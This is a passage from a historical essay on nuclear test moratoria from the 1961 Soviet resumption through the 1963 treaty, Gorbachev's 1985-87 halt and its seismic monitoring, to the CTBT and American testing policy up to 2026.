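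The Soviet Union had a strong military case for testing. Bethe's panel had judged in 1958 that it was behind in nearly every weight class of warhead, and by 1961 its designers had gone almost three years without a test. In the White House's *Nuclear Testing and Disarmament* (1962), the text of his address of 2 March 1962, Kennedy said that more than half of the autumn 1961 tests had gone towards new weapons. Fourteen were of light, powerful devices of one megaton or more, which brought the Soviet total in that class to 30, compared with 20 American tests before the moratorium. Other shots tested existing weapons or measured how high-altitude explosions affect radar and radio. Kennedy was justifying his own tests and had a reason to play up Soviet gains, but he conceded that the series had not given the Soviet Union superiority. The breadth of the programme suggests that weapon designers had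 been waiting to do this work. Khrushchev gave Nehru a cruder version of the argument, which repeated the matching rule of 1958. He said that the Soviet Union had tested less than the West, and that if the West would not disarm it should accept "parity with respect to the amount of explosions".

The Berlin crisis better explains the timing of the Soviet tests and the publicity around them. West Berlin lay deep inside East Germany, and American, British and French troops were there under occupation rights dating from 1945. Khrushchev wanted to sign a peace treaty with East Germany that would end those rights, so that the Western powers would need East German permission to reach the city. In August the East Germans began to build the Wall. Time reported that Khrushchev told two visiting British politicians he had resumed testing to shock the West into negotiating over Germany. The White House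 (1961) called Berlin a pretext, since the Soviet government had created the crisis itself. The Soviet government may have been to blame, but the crisis could still have influenced Khrushchev's decision to test. His boast about 100-megaton bombs was probably meant to frighten people, because Soviet missiles could not carry so heavy a warhead, as Kennedy noted in March.

French testing, the Soviet Union's stated reason for resuming its own tests, explains the decision least well. France had finished its first four atmospheric tests by 25 April 1961, and Khrushchev told Kennedy in June that he would not resume testing before the United States did. The Soviet government had threatened on 15 May to resume if France went on testing, but Charles Stelle, the acting American representative at Geneva, pointed out in September that France had not tested since. From the mid-1960s France carried out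 50 atmospheric tests in the South Pacific, and the Soviet Union did not return to atmospheric testing, which also counts against the explanation. Jacobson and Stein allow that the Soviet Union may have had a real worry behind the excuse, that French bombs would strengthen NATO in the long run and make China more determined to have its own.

Project Syndicate and Burr and Montford both stress pressure from the weapons establishments. This pressure explains why the moratorium was fragile but not which side ended it, since Kennedy resisted the same pressure until September. He seems to have cared more about foreign opinion. The Soviet Union drew less foreign criticism than he would have expected. The leaders of some two dozen non-aligned countries opened a conference in Belgrade on the day of the first Soviet test, and while they deplored the test, they were almost as critical of the United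 States.

Inspectors looking for secret underground explosions would have found nothing, because the Soviet Union announced its tests and held most of them in the open air. Inspecting the preparations for these tests would have been more useful. That summer Dean and McCloy had offered to let Soviet or neutral experts inspect the American test sites if Americans could do the same in the Soviet Union. Soviet officials rejected this several times as "impractical".

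### Whether the Soviet Union broke a promise

Kennedy said in March 1962 that the Soviet Union "callously broke its moratorium". He said both countries had voluntarily subscribed to the moratorium in 1958, but left out Eisenhower's statement of December 1959 that the United States was free to resume testing. A Soviet lawyer could fairly have replied that there was no agreement to break, since the United States had publicly released itself twenty months before the Soviet Union resumed testing.

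That defence answers the charge of breaking an agreement, but in August 1959 the Soviet government had also promised not to test unless the West did, and had asked for no American promise in return. Khrushchev gave Kennedy the same assurance in Vienna. The French tests were a weak excuse, since Khrushchev had not treated the earlier ones as releasing him from the promise. So the Soviet Union broke a unilateral promise, though not a contract. In its statement of 30 August, the White House accused the Soviet government of hypocrisy and of ending the moratorium by a "unilateral decision", but was careful not to accuse it of violating an agreement.

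The Soviet resumption would have been much harder to defend in Belgrade if the United States, whose terms were loose, had also promised not to resume testing first. But nothing suggests that a firmer American promise would have stopped Khrushchev, who had hoped the United States would resume testing only because that would have given him an excuse.

### What secret preparation did to the less ready side

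Kennedy had considered preparing a test series in the summer of 1961 but decided against it. He reasoned that in a country as open as the United States, preparations for a major series would leak and other governments would take them as a decision to test. He would then face all the criticism for testing without getting any data. The Soviet government could prepare in secret, so it did not face this risk.

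As a result, the first American tests were minor. Workers had already been preparing tunnels in Nevada for research on detection and on peaceful uses of explosions, which probably helps explain how the United States could fire a shot two weeks after the Soviet one. Large explosions had to be in the atmosphere, and Kennedy did not announce preparations for those until 2 November. The first took place on 25 April 1962, nearly eight months after the Soviet series began.

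In the repeated game, the incentive to cheat depends on how long cheating can go unpunished, and slow detection is only one cause of delay. American stations detected the Soviet test on the day it happened, but the full reply took 236 days. If each round of the game lasts two months, a delay of about four rounds raises the lowest discount factor at which restraint is the better choice from 0.50 to 0.84. This calculation slightly overstates the effect, because the small underground tests were a partial reply. Still, poor readiness weakens a withdrawal condition in much the same way as poor verification does.

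Kennedy said in his March address that the United States now knew enough "never to offer again an uninspected moratorium". He also rejected a moratorium during which the United States would keep its test preparations permanently up to date. His government had studied this option and found it "impossible of execution". He said that first-rate scientists would not stay focused on an experiment that might never take place, particularly "in a society of free choice", and that large laboratories could not remain on standby waiting for another country to break its word. He feared that during a second moratorium the Soviet Union would study its 1961 results and quietly prepare its next series while American work stagnated.

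In the address, Kennedy also offered to cancel the tests if the Soviet Union signed a fully effective treaty before they were ready to start in late April. Later in March, in his *Statement by the President on Nuclear Test Inspection*, he explained that an effective treaty required an international organisation with the power to make a limited number of on-site inspections. The Soviet Union had refused this for years, and the tests went ahead.

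By this time hardly any nuclear power wanted another moratorium. Glenn Seaborg, the head of the Atomic Energy Commission, wrote to Rusk in October 1961 opposing an uncontrolled moratorium, according to a document list in the Office of the Historian's *October 1961*. When India and other countries asked the General Assembly that autumn to call for a return to the moratorium, 71 countries voted in favour. The 20 that voted against included the United States, Britain and the Soviet bloc.

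### How restraint returned

The outline of a deal was available early. On 27 November 1961, just after finishing a large test series, the Soviet government proposed a ban on tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, which each country would monitor with its own instruments. It also wanted a moratorium on underground tests. The proposal was close to what Kennedy and Macmillan had offered in September, and Soviet officials cited that offer in support. The West now refused, mainly because it wanted to be free to run its own atmospheric tests. As in 1958, each side proposed to stop when the other had more to lose by stopping. By the end of 1962 both had finished large atmospheric series, which removed this obstacle for a while.

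In October 1962 the Soviet Union and the United States came close to nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. Kennedy and Khrushchev then resumed discussing a test ban in private letters. They came closer to agreeing on inspections than their governments ever had. Khrushchev was willing to consider two or three a year, and Kennedy was prepared to accept six or even five instead of the usual eight to ten. Neither moved further, and they could not agree on how inspectors would work. Khrushchev also rejected a treaty that left out underground tests until late spring 1963.

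In his *American University Commencement* speech on 10 June 1963, Kennedy (1963) announced that high-level talks on a test ban would soon begin in Moscow. He also said that the United States did not propose to test in the atmosphere "so long as other states do not do so", and added, "We will not be the first to resume."

Kennedy's pledge had a withdrawal condition but no end date and no inspectors, and he made it fifteen months after rejecting uninspected moratoria. The two positions did not quite contradict each other. The pledge covered only atmospheric tests, which American stations could detect from outside the Soviet Union, and American laboratories could keep their staff by continuing to test underground. The United States gave up little in the short run, since neither country had tested in the atmosphere for about half a year. But the withdrawal condition was broad. "Other states"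 included France and, before long, China, so an atmospheric test by either would have released Kennedy from a pledge he had made mainly to influence the Soviet Union.

Khrushchev called it the best speech by any president since Roosevelt, and his government broadcast a translation and let newspapers print it.

### The treaty of August 1963

Kennedy sent the diplomat Averell Harriman to Moscow in July. Harriman began by asking for a ban on tests in all four environments, including underground. The Office of the Historian's *Telegram 154 from Moscow, July 16* records him suggesting that American, British and Soviet scientists meet to discuss their disagreement about identifying underground events. The negotiators soon gave up on banning underground tests. They agreed on a text after twelve days of talks, and the three foreign ministers signed it on 5 August.

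The Limited Test Ban Treaty prohibits nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water, as well as underground explosions that spread radioactive debris beyond the testing country's borders. It provides for no inspectors, control posts or international organisation. Other countries can detect an atmospheric test without visiting the site, by collecting debris that drifts across borders. By banning only what each party could observe from outside, the negotiators avoided the dispute that had occupied the Geneva talks for three years. Weapon designers could still test underground, and such tests became routine.

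The treaty has unlimited duration, but Article IV lets a party withdraw with three months' notice if it decides for itself that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its "supreme interests". This condition is vaguer than the Soviet trigger of 1959, since almost anything could count as an extraordinary event. The notice period is the improvement, at about forty-five times the 49 hours of 1961. Even so, three months was less than half the time the United States had needed to prepare for atmospheric tests, and a party that cheated would give no notice.

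This worried the Joint Chiefs, whose opposition could have defeated the treaty in the Senate. As late as April 1963 they had argued that the United States needed to test "in all environments" to achieve or maintain superiority. According to Burr and Montford, they dropped their opposition on condition that the government met their demands on testing and better monitoring. The four safeguards they required were an energetic programme of underground tests, modern laboratories able to keep good scientists, the facilities to resume atmospheric testing promptly, and improved means of detecting violations. The third was very close to the standby readiness that Kennedy had called impossible in March 1962. It was more feasible now because underground testing gave the laboratories real work, which a complete moratorium had not. But to get the military to accept a limit on testing, the government had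 to promise to do a lot of it. The Senate approved the treaty in September by 80 votes to 19.

France and China refused to sign. China exploded its first bomb in October 1964 and tested in the atmosphere another 22 times up to 1980. Under Kennedy's June pledge, any of those tests would have freed the United States to resume testing in the atmosphere. Either superpower could also have called them extraordinary events and withdrawn from the treaty, but neither did. The treaty did not automatically lapse when an outsider tested, and each superpower could keep improving its weapons underground, so a French or Chinese explosion gave them little reason to leave.

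### Etzioni's "Kennedy experiment"

In his 1967 article "The Kennedy Experiment", the sociologist Amitai Etzioni treated the events of 1963 as a practical test of the idea behind Osgood's GRIT, that one side can start a chain of concessions by making small ones first. He argued that Kennedy made a unilateral gesture, Khrushchev answered it, and the exchange led to bigger steps until the process stalled in the autumn.

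Russia Matters lists many steps that followed the speech. The two governments agreed on a hotline within ten days, and then on the treaty. In the following months, they announced parallel cuts in military spending and in the production of bomb material, and there were small troop withdrawals in Central Europe. They did not negotiate these later measures in detail. Matthew Bunn, in his Belfer Center article, agrees that the strategy worked and adds that Etzioni overlooked further initiatives under President Johnson.

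It is less clear that the June pledge caused what followed. Kennedy announced in the same speech that Khrushchev had already agreed to the Moscow talks, so the pledge cannot have produced them. The missile crisis had frightened both men. A piece in the New York Review of Books argued that the treaty might never have come about without that shock and without Khrushchev's need to escape the cost of the arms race, which was holding down Soviet living standards. *Back from the Brink* (Weil, 2011), an undergraduate thesis that compares several explanations of Khrushchev's policy, also gives the crisis the main role, arguing that it made Khrushchev rethink his beliefs. The dispute with China may also have contributed. Moscow and Beijing were quarrelling openly that July, and Harriman believed that Khrushchev wanted the treaty partly to isolate the Chinese.

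It helps a little to compare June 1963 with September 1961, when Kennedy also offered Khrushchev an uninspected halt to atmospheric testing. Khrushchev scornfully refused the 1961 offer but signed a treaty within two months of the 1963 one. Etzioni's supporters can point out that Kennedy's manner had changed. In 1961 he made a joint proposal with a six-day deadline, designed to embarrass, and ordered his own tests before it expired, whereas in 1963 he simply stopped atmospheric testing and announced it. But the circumstances had changed at least as much. In September 1961 the Soviet Union had a year's worth of prepared tests waiting, and by June 1963 it had carried out well over a hundred, so a friendlier offer in 1961 would probably have failed too. Kennedy's 1963 speech may still have mattered, since Khrushchev plainly liked it and gave up his objection to a limited treaty at about that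 time.

The other objection is that the concessions required little sacrifice. Each government could later take back anything it gave up, and both militaries accepted the most important concession, the end of atmospheric testing, largely because they could go on testing underground.

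## The Soviet moratorium of 1985 to 1987, which the United States did not join

The United States and the Soviet Union kept testing underground for two decades after the 1963 treaty. A second treaty, signed in 1974, limited each explosion to 150 kilotons, though the United States had not ratified it by 1985. Mikhail Gorbachev halted all Soviet tests on 6 August 1985 and asked the United States to do the same. It refused, but the Soviet Union kept its moratorium for almost 19 months.

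### The offer and its extensions

The idea for the moratorium came at least partly from an American lobby group. As the Los Angeles Times reported in *Soviets Ready for Moratorium on Atomic Tests*, the group first proposed it to the State Department, which refused in a letter of 31 December 1984. The group then wrote to Moscow and received a favourable answer in April 1985.

The diplomat Safronchuk (1985) circulated Gorbachev's statement announcing a halt to Soviet nuclear tests at the United Nations in *Letter dated 30 July 1985 from the Acting Permanent Representative*. The halt would last until 1 January 1986, and longer if the United States refrained from testing. An American test before that date would therefore remove the stated reason for extending the halt, but would not end it early. In a letter of 5 December, Gorbachev (1985) told Reagan that he was ready to extend it, but only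 if the United States reciprocated. He then extended it five times, although the United States did not reciprocate.

| Soviet statement | How long the halt would last |
|---|---|
| 29 July 1985 | Until 1 January 1986, or longer if the United States stopped |
| 15 January 1986 | Until 31 March, or longer on the same condition |
| March 1986 | Until the next American test |
| May 1986 | Until 6 August |
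| 18 August 1986 | Until 1 January 1987 |
| 18 December 1986 | Until the first American test of 1987 |

Some of these extensions came late, so by its own terms the Soviet Union was free to test for two weeks in January 1986, about a month in April and May, and twelve days in August, but it did not. The spring gap began when the United States tested on 10 April. The next day the Soviet government declared itself "free from the unilateral commitment", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets to End Moratorium on Nuclear Testing*. Gorbachev renewed the halt in May, shortly after the reactor accident at Chernobyl.

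In a secret note of 8 December 1986, seven senior Soviet officials counted 23 American tests during the moratorium. According to the yearbook chapter *Nuclear explosions*, Pravda put the number at 24 on 19 December, including four tests that the United States had not announced.

A tit-for-tat player would have resumed testing after the first American test. Gorbachev acted more as Osgood had advised and continued the moratorium for a considerable time, even though the United States did not reciprocate. But this probably made his deadlines less believable. After April 1986, American officials had good reason to doubt that another American test would lead to a Soviet one.

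### Why the United States refused

Reagan first responded that the United States was behind the Soviet Union militarily. According to NZPA-Reuter's *Reagan not ready yet*, he would join a permanent ban only once the country had caught up, and in the meantime he invited a Soviet team to watch a test in Nevada.

He gave a fuller list of reasons in a speech on 23 September 1986 (Reagan Library, 1986). He said tests showed whether weapons worked, and had helped fix a fault in the Polaris missile's warhead that would have disabled most of the submarine force. They also showed whether satellites and ships could survive a nuclear attack, helped designers adapt bombs to a new aircraft, and guarded against a Soviet breakthrough. Von Hippel (2013), a physicist who informally advised the Soviet side, adds that the administration wanted new warheads for the MX and Trident II missiles, and an X-ray laser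 powered by a nuclear explosion.

American spokesmen also said that the Soviet Union had stopped testing only after deploying a new generation of warheads. Eisenhower made much the same complaint in 1958. Gorbachev replied that he had broken off an unfinished programme, and that the two countries had carried out about the same number of tests in 1985 before the halt.

Most of the American reasons would have applied even if the Soviet Union had kept its word. The White House said in December 1985 that testing "will be required" as long as the United States relied on nuclear weapons for deterrence (Reagan Library, 1985). It called a complete ban a long-term objective, to follow deep arms cuts, better verification and a better balance of conventional forces. Unlike a player in the prisoner's dilemma, the administration seems to have preferred mutual testing to mutual restraint, at least for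 the time being. If so, the threat of renewed Soviet testing could not have persuaded it to stop.

Like Kennedy in 1962, Reagan accused the Soviet Union of breaking the previous moratorium and did not mention that Eisenhower had already declared the United States free to test. His claim that Soviet preparations had given the Soviet Union a head start in 1961 was better supported.

Gorbachev's December letter offered more on verification than his predecessors had. Time reported that he would let American inspectors into the Soviet Union to resolve questions about cheating if the United States joined the halt, and that Reagan responded by suggesting a meeting of experts. But the administration wanted to discuss the existing treaties first. In March 1986 it invited Soviet experts to Nevada to examine CORRTEX, according to another statement in the Reagan Library (1986). This system estimates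 the size of an explosion from how fast the shock wave crushes a cable placed in a hole near the bomb. It could help show whether an announced test exceeded 150 kilotons, but it could not detect secret tests, because someone had to install the cable beforehand.

The charge of propaganda was partly true. Soviet leaders carefully planned publicity for the moratorium, and the December 1986 note even recommended a broadcast late in the week, when Western media covered world events most fully. But a government can seek publicity for a real concession. Gorbachev made this point about his disarmament proposals in general to visiting American congressmen in April 1986. According to the National Security Archive, he asked them "why not catch Gorbachev at his word" if the proposals were propaganda.

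### American seismometers near Semipalatinsk

In October 1985 Evgeny Velikhov, a Soviet physicist close to Gorbachev, suggested that a private organisation could monitor the halt if the American government would not. After a workshop in Moscow in May 1986, the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to set up seismic stations near both countries' test sites. The NRDC had no seismologists, so it had to recruit them from universities. Three participants describe these events in von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran (2026), *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War*.

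Accounts differ on who approved this. Von Hippel and his co-authors say Velikhov sought government approval over a weekend before signing. Christopher Paine, then a congressional aide, says Velikhov signed without clearance from Gorbachev or the Politburo (*Christopher Paine Oral History*). The CPSU Central Committee's formal approval, *On building seismic stations* (1986), is dated 9 July, the day the American team arrived in Kazakhstan with its equipment. Velikhov later told von Hippel that many Politburo members had objected to such one-sided openness. When Gorbachev wondered whether to let the project continue, Velikhov replied that the Americans were already there.

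The three stations stood 200 to 300 kilometres from the test site near Semipalatinsk, according to *The Soviet-American Project for Monitoring Underground Nuclear Tests*, a Russian history of the project by Amramina and Pilipenko (2018). The team began with portable instruments on the surface, and in 1987 put better ones in boreholes about 100 metres deep, where there was less background noise.

The seismologists recorded higher frequencies than those normally used to study earthquakes. An underground explosion produces relatively more high-frequency waves than an earthquake does, so it is easier to pick out at those frequencies. In 1979, for example, a Norwegian array recorded a half-kiloton explosion at Semipalatinsk during a magnitude 5.8 earthquake near the Aleutian Islands. The earthquake hid the explosion at low frequencies, but the explosion stood out at slightly higher ones. Von Hippel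 showed Gorbachev this record in July 1986.

Amramina and Pilipenko report that three such stations could reliably detect explosions of about 0.01 kilotons, equivalent to ten tonnes of chemical explosive. They also discuss decoupling, which means muffling an explosion by setting it off in a cavity. When the United States tried this in a Mississippi salt mine in 1966, the cavity weakened the signal by a factor of about 60, less than the predicted 200. With that much muffling, a 0.6-kiloton test would look roughly like an unmuffled test of 0.01 kilotons, so the Soviet Union could have hidden only very small tests at Semipalatinsk.

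The project also helped explain why American officials kept accusing the Soviet Union of exceeding the 150-kiloton limit. Seismic waves lose less energy in the rock under Semipalatinsk than under Nevada, so the same bomb could produce a signal more than twice as large at Semipalatinsk. Analysts who ignored this difference overestimated Soviet yields.

The project had serious gaps as a check on the moratorium. The stations arrived eleven months after the moratorium began, and the team did not test their sensitivity with chemical explosions until September 1987, after the moratorium had ended. The Americans could not enter the test site, and three stations around one site could not rule out a small test elsewhere in the Soviet Union. Participants told Amramina and Pilipenko that seismologists already knew most of what the project found.

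Its main effect was political. Paine thinks American officials had insisted on monitoring inside the Soviet Union because they expected the Soviet government to refuse. The Soviet government had now agreed, but in November 1986 the State Department would not let the Soviet seismologists into Nevada to choose sites for their stations. The administration could still argue that nobody had shown how to verify a complete ban, but it could no longer say that Soviet secrecy made it impossible to try.

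### The vote in the House

On 8 August 1986 the House of Representatives voted 234 to 155 to stop American tests above one kiloton for a year, provided the Soviet Union did the same and accepted stronger verification (Voteview's *Key Vote 99th Congress > House > Vote 726* (1986)). The League of Conservation Voters' *Nuclear Test Ban* gives the period as nine months. Paine, who helped design the measure, says he made it reciprocal to avoid the usual accusation of "unilateral disarmament". He also arranged a display about the new seismometers in the lobby that members crossed on their way to vote.

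It is hard to know how many votes the display changed. The House had passed a resolution calling for test ban talks in February, months before any American seismometer reached Kazakhstan. Reagan attacked the August measure in a radio address and threatened to veto the defence bill that contained it, and the measure never became law.

Gorbachev extended the moratorium ten days after the vote. FBIS (1986), an American government service that monitored foreign broadcasts, judged that his speech was aimed mainly at Reagan's critics in Western Europe and the United States. The timing fits this reading, though it does not show that the vote caused the extension.

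### How the moratorium ended

By the spring of 1986 Gorbachev was already under pressure at home to resume testing. In a secret note of 8 December, available as the Wilson Center's *Proposal on the Expiration of the Unilateral Soviet Moratorium on Nuclear Testing* (1986), officials including the foreign and defence ministers wrote that the moratorium had been of great political importance but that continuing it "might cause harm to our security". They recommended resuming only after the first American test of 1987, and offering to stop again whenever the United States did. They also wanted to keep the number of Soviet tests in 1987 near its pre-moratorium level, to preserve the goodwill they had gained.

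The Soviet government announced this policy on 18 December. A White House spokesman called the decision irrelevant to American policy, according to NZPA-Reuter's *Soviet N-tests to resume*.

The United States tested on 3 February 1987 (Associated Press, *U.S. conducts the year's 1st nuclear test*, 1987), and the Soviet Union said it was no longer bound by its moratorium. Western diplomats in Geneva thought the Soviets would need only a week to prepare a test (NZPA-Reuter, *Soviet N-test 'ready in week'*). The moratorium had apparently done little harm to Soviet readiness. Before resuming, the Soviet authorities told the American team to switch off its instruments for at least three days (NZPA-AP, *Soviets to resume N-testing*).

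The first Soviet test after the moratorium took place at Semipalatinsk on 26 February. A Soviet general promised "only a minimum number" of tests, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A-Test Not Part of Series*. By 18 September the Soviet Union had carried out 16, more than two a month. It had counted one and a half American tests a month during its moratorium.

### Whether it achieved anything

The moratorium failed to stop American testing, which continued throughout, and the Soviet Union eventually resumed its own tests, as it had said it would. But the end was more orderly than in 1961. The Soviet government gave almost seven weeks' warning, named a clear trigger for resuming and waited for it.

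Some people who worked on the issue argue that the moratorium succeeded more slowly, by changing American politics. House votes offer some evidence for this. The House again voted for a reciprocal one-kiloton limit in May 1987, by 234 to 187, and in April 1988, by 214 to 186. Support for the limit therefore survived the Soviet resumption of testing, although it fell from 60 per cent of the votes cast to 54. Paine says that the Senate never accepted the limit, but that pressure from Congress forced Reagan to agree to renewed, step-by-step talks on a test ban. The two governments announced such talks in September 1987, to begin with verification of the 1974 treaty.

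Those talks led to the joint verification experiments of 1988. Soviet scientists measured an American nuclear explosion in Nevada on 17 August, and American scientists measured a Soviet one at Semipalatinsk on 14 September. Two years earlier, the State Department had kept Soviet seismologists out of Nevada. The seismic project had set a precedent for this kind of access, which probably made the experiments easier for both governments to accept. But Reagan's position contributed at least as much. He had been inviting Soviet experts to measure an American test since August 1985, and the White House treated the results as proof that CORRTEX worked (Reagan Library, 1988). The experiments also required two more nuclear explosions, and Paine suspected the two weapons establishments of cooperating to continue testing under agreed limits.

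The link to the testing halts of 1990 to 1992 is weaker still. Von Hippel and his co-authors trace the American law of 1992 back to the House measure of 1986, and some of the same people worked on both. But by 1992 the Soviet Union had collapsed, which removed much of the military case for new warheads, and Congress might well have acted without Gorbachev's example.

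## Nuclear testing moratoria since 1990

The Soviet Union carried out its last nuclear test on 24 October 1990. Within six years all five established nuclear powers (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) had stopped testing, mostly through unilateral promises. The moratorium of 1958 lasted less than three years, but the United States has not tested since September 1992, even though other countries have carried out more than twenty tests in that time. Some of those tests met a condition that allowed the United States to resume.

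### Three halts in two years

The Soviet Union stopped testing before it announced a halt. Testing had become deeply unpopular in Kazakhstan, which closed the Semipalatinsk test site on 29 August 1991, as Kosherbayev and Floyd (2026) recall in their *Joint Statement*. On 5 October Gorbachev suspended tests for a year and said he hoped the other nuclear powers would follow. The United States had refused to join his earlier moratorium. After the Soviet Union collapsed that December, Boris Yeltsin's Russian government took over the new moratorium and kept extending it.

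France followed on 8 April 1992, when its prime minister, Pierre Bérégovoy, told parliament that the country would suspend its Pacific tests until the end of the year. France would decide whether to test in 1993 based on what the other nuclear powers did in the meantime.

In the United States, Congress imposed the halt on President George H. W. Bush, who wanted to continue testing. In October 1992 he signed a spending bill that contained the Hatfield-Exon-Mitchell amendment. The bill was awkward to veto because it also funded a giant particle accelerator in Texas, his home state. The amendment banned all tests until July 1993 and allowed up to fifteen over the next three years, mainly to make warheads safer. It banned all underground tests after 30 September 1996 "unless a foreign state conducts a nuclear test after this date", as quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear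 Weapons Tests* (2025). Britain used the Nevada test site, so its tests stopped too.

This withdrawal condition was unusually broad. Eisenhower's 1958 offer named only the Soviet Union, but the 1992 clause covered a test by anyone, including an ally or a country with a few crude bombs. One such test would lift the ban permanently, because the clause had no provision for restoring it. The United States would then be allowed, but not required, to resume testing.

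Bill Clinton, who became president in January 1993, decided not to conduct the fifteen tests. On 3 July he extended the halt until at least September 1994, on condition that no other country tested. If one did, he would order the Department of Energy to prepare to test while he asked Congress for approval.

### What happened when other countries tested

China had made no promise to stop testing, and on 5 October 1993 it tested at Lop Nur, its site in the western desert. Clinton ordered preparations for American tests in 1994, as he had said he would, but in March 1994 he extended the moratorium for another year. His July statement had committed him only to preparing, so he could respond firmly without ending the moratorium and had several months to decide whether to test. By then negotiations on a worldwide test ban had opened in Geneva, and an American test would probably have wrecked them.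 China tested twice more in 1994. In January 1995 Clinton extended the moratorium again, until a test ban treaty came into force.

In June 1995 France's new president, Jacques Chirac, announced that the country would resume testing with a final series of up to eight tests in the Pacific. France carried out six between September 1995 and January 1996, despite riots in Tahiti and boycotts of French wine, and then stopped permanently. Chirac could have cited the Chinese tests, but his main argument was that French scientists needed more data before they could rely on simulation, which had little to do with what other countries were doing. The United States did not resume testing, even though China had met its condition for doing so.

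As the date in the American law approached, Senators Kyl and Reid proposed an amendment that would have eased the coming ban. According to the Congressional Record for 1996, the Clinton administration objected that the amendment risked "delaying or derailing" the treaty talks when they might be about to succeed. The amendment failed. China carried out its last announced test on 29 July 1996 and declared a moratorium starting the next day.

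India tested on 11 and 13 May 1998, and Pakistan answered with tests on 28 and 30 May. These were the first foreign tests after 30 September 1996, so they met the condition in the American law and ended its ban on testing. The United States responded with economic sanctions and did not test. North Korea tested six times between October 2006 and September 2017, after the ban had already ended.

The clause's wording dates from 1992, and its condition had been met 27 years before Congress restated it in the defence bill for 2026. The Washington Times (2025) nevertheless reported that the bill would end the moratorium and authorise the Pentagon to resume testing. The clause is now in the U.S. Code's *Testing of nuclear weapons*, with the 1996 date unchanged. *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, a 2026 proposal by Nevada congressman Horsford, would ban explosive tests unless a foreign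 state tested after the new law took effect or there was a technical need, and the president would have to give Congress at least 180 days' notice.

### Why the United States did not use its freedom to test

The United States did not resume testing after 1998 partly because of which countries had tested. A withdrawal condition protects a country against falling behind a rival that cheats, and India, Pakistan and North Korea were not going to overtake the United States in warhead design. An American test also would not have undone theirs.

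The laboratories had also found another way to maintain the arsenal. Under the science-based stockpile stewardship programme, begun in 1993, they take ageing warheads apart to inspect them, replace worn components and simulate explosions on supercomputers. They check the simulations against records of past tests and against subcritical experiments, in which conventional explosives compress nuclear material without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction. The Congressional Research Service counts 34 such experiments since the moratorium began. Every year the directors of the three weapons laboratories and the head of Strategic Command assess the condition of the weapons for the president and Congress. In August 2024 the head of the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which runs the programme, said the United States had "no technical reasons" to test.

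Stewardship partly solved Kennedy's problem of keeping good scientists during a moratorium by giving them real, well-funded work that did not involve nuclear explosions. For 2026, the NNSA requested $4.2 billion for the research account that pays for most of stewardship.

The United States is much less ready to carry out an actual explosion. Since 1993 the official goal has been to be able to test within 24 to 36 months of a presidential decision, and the NNSA has had no separate budget for this since 2010. A 2012 National Academies study found that environmental and safety rules would cause more of the delay than the equipment, though the president could waive the rules by declaring a national emergency. The United States would therefore take far longer to respond to a rival's test than it did in 1961, and the reason for responding might well have passed by then.

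The United States also had more to lose than anyone else from a general return to testing. It has carried out 1,054 tests, more than half of all those ever conducted, whereas China is known to have carried out 45. American scientists therefore have far more data with which to check their simulations. If everyone resumed, the Chinese would learn more from each new test than the Americans would. Experts interviewed by Losey (2025) for Defense News agreed that other countries would follow an American test and use the chance to catch up. In prisoner's dilemma terms, the United States now preferred mutual restraint to mutual testing, whereas the Reagan administration had preferred mutual testing.

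The Congressional Research Service cites a former official of the first Trump administration who argued in 2024 that the United States should test new weapons to stay ahead of the Russian and Chinese arsenals combined. The case for testing is stronger for new designs than for old ones, because past tests give scientists less information about a warhead that differs from those already tested. But the United States has not yet built a warhead that its laboratories said would need a test to be certified.

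### The treaty that is not in force

The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT) opened for signature in September 1996. It bans all nuclear explosions, and the five established nuclear powers agreed during the negotiations that this means any test producing a self-sustaining chain reaction, however small. This "zero-yield" standard has no threshold of the kind negotiators discussed in 1960. The secret hydronuclear experiments of 1960 and 1961 would almost certainly have violated it.

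The treaty needs ratification by 44 named countries to come into force, and nine of those ratifications are missing. India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed but not ratified. The US Senate rejected the treaty in October 1999 by 51 votes to 48. Russia ratified in 2000 and revoked its ratification in November 2023 but remains a signatory, which puts it in the same legal position as the United States. Kommersant (2026), a Russian newspaper, reported in September 2026 that a 179th country had recently ratified, but ratifications by other countries cannot replace the missing nine.

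The CTBT also requires six months' notice of withdrawal, up from three in the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty, though the grounds for withdrawal are the same. The CTBT is not in force, so no country has to give this notice yet. The moratoria that have held since the 1990s are still national policies, and the governments that declared them can end them at any time.

The monitoring system, by contrast, is largely built and operating. The treaty organisation in Vienna collects data from about 300 stations. Seismometers detect shaking in the ground, underwater microphones and infrasound sensors detect explosions in the sea and the air, and other stations sample the air for radioactive particles and gases. The organisation's head, Robert Floyd, says the network can identify explosions equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more. The experts who met in Geneva in 1958 had expected their proposed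 network to detect most underground explosions down to about 5,000 tonnes.

Below 500 tonnes, the network may still detect an event without providing enough data to identify it. The treaty allows for on-site inspections at short notice in such cases, but countries cannot request one yet because the treaty is not in force. In November 2026, around 250 experts from more than 60 countries took part in an inspection exercise in Namibia, according to Kommersant.

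### From doubts to threats

The first serious American threat to resume testing came in 2020, though no test followed. In May, the press reported that officials in the first Trump administration had discussed a test as a way to pressure Russia and China in arms control talks. The Senate's defence bill included at least $10 million to shorten the time needed to prepare a test, and the House voted to block funding for testing, as The Hill's *House votes to block funding for nuclear testing* recounts.

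American officials had also started to question whether other countries were observing their moratoria. Since 2019 the State Department has stated in its annual compliance report that Russia carried out experiments with more than zero yield. In 2019 it also said China had "probably carried out multiple nuclear weapon-related tests or experiments in 2018", though it did not conclude that China had violated the treaty.

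On 30 October 2025 President Trump announced that he had told the Department of War, as his administration calls the Pentagon, to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. His meaning was unclear. *A Return to Nuclear Testing* (Lewis and Stein, 2025) pointed out that the Department of Energy, not the Department of War, tests nuclear weapons. Some listeners thought he was talking about missiles, which Russia had just been testing, and statements by the vice president and the secretary of defence did not settle the question. The energy secretary, Chris Wright, then said the planned tests would involve no nuclear explosions. Trump, however, said in a television interview that Russia and China were testing secretly.

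"Equal basis" is a matching rule, like the one Khrushchev used in 1958 and 1961, and such a rule requires an agreed count of what the other side has done. The United States would carry out no tests if it matched only those Russia and China had announced, but matching the tests it suspected could mean a programme of very small explosions in secret tunnels.

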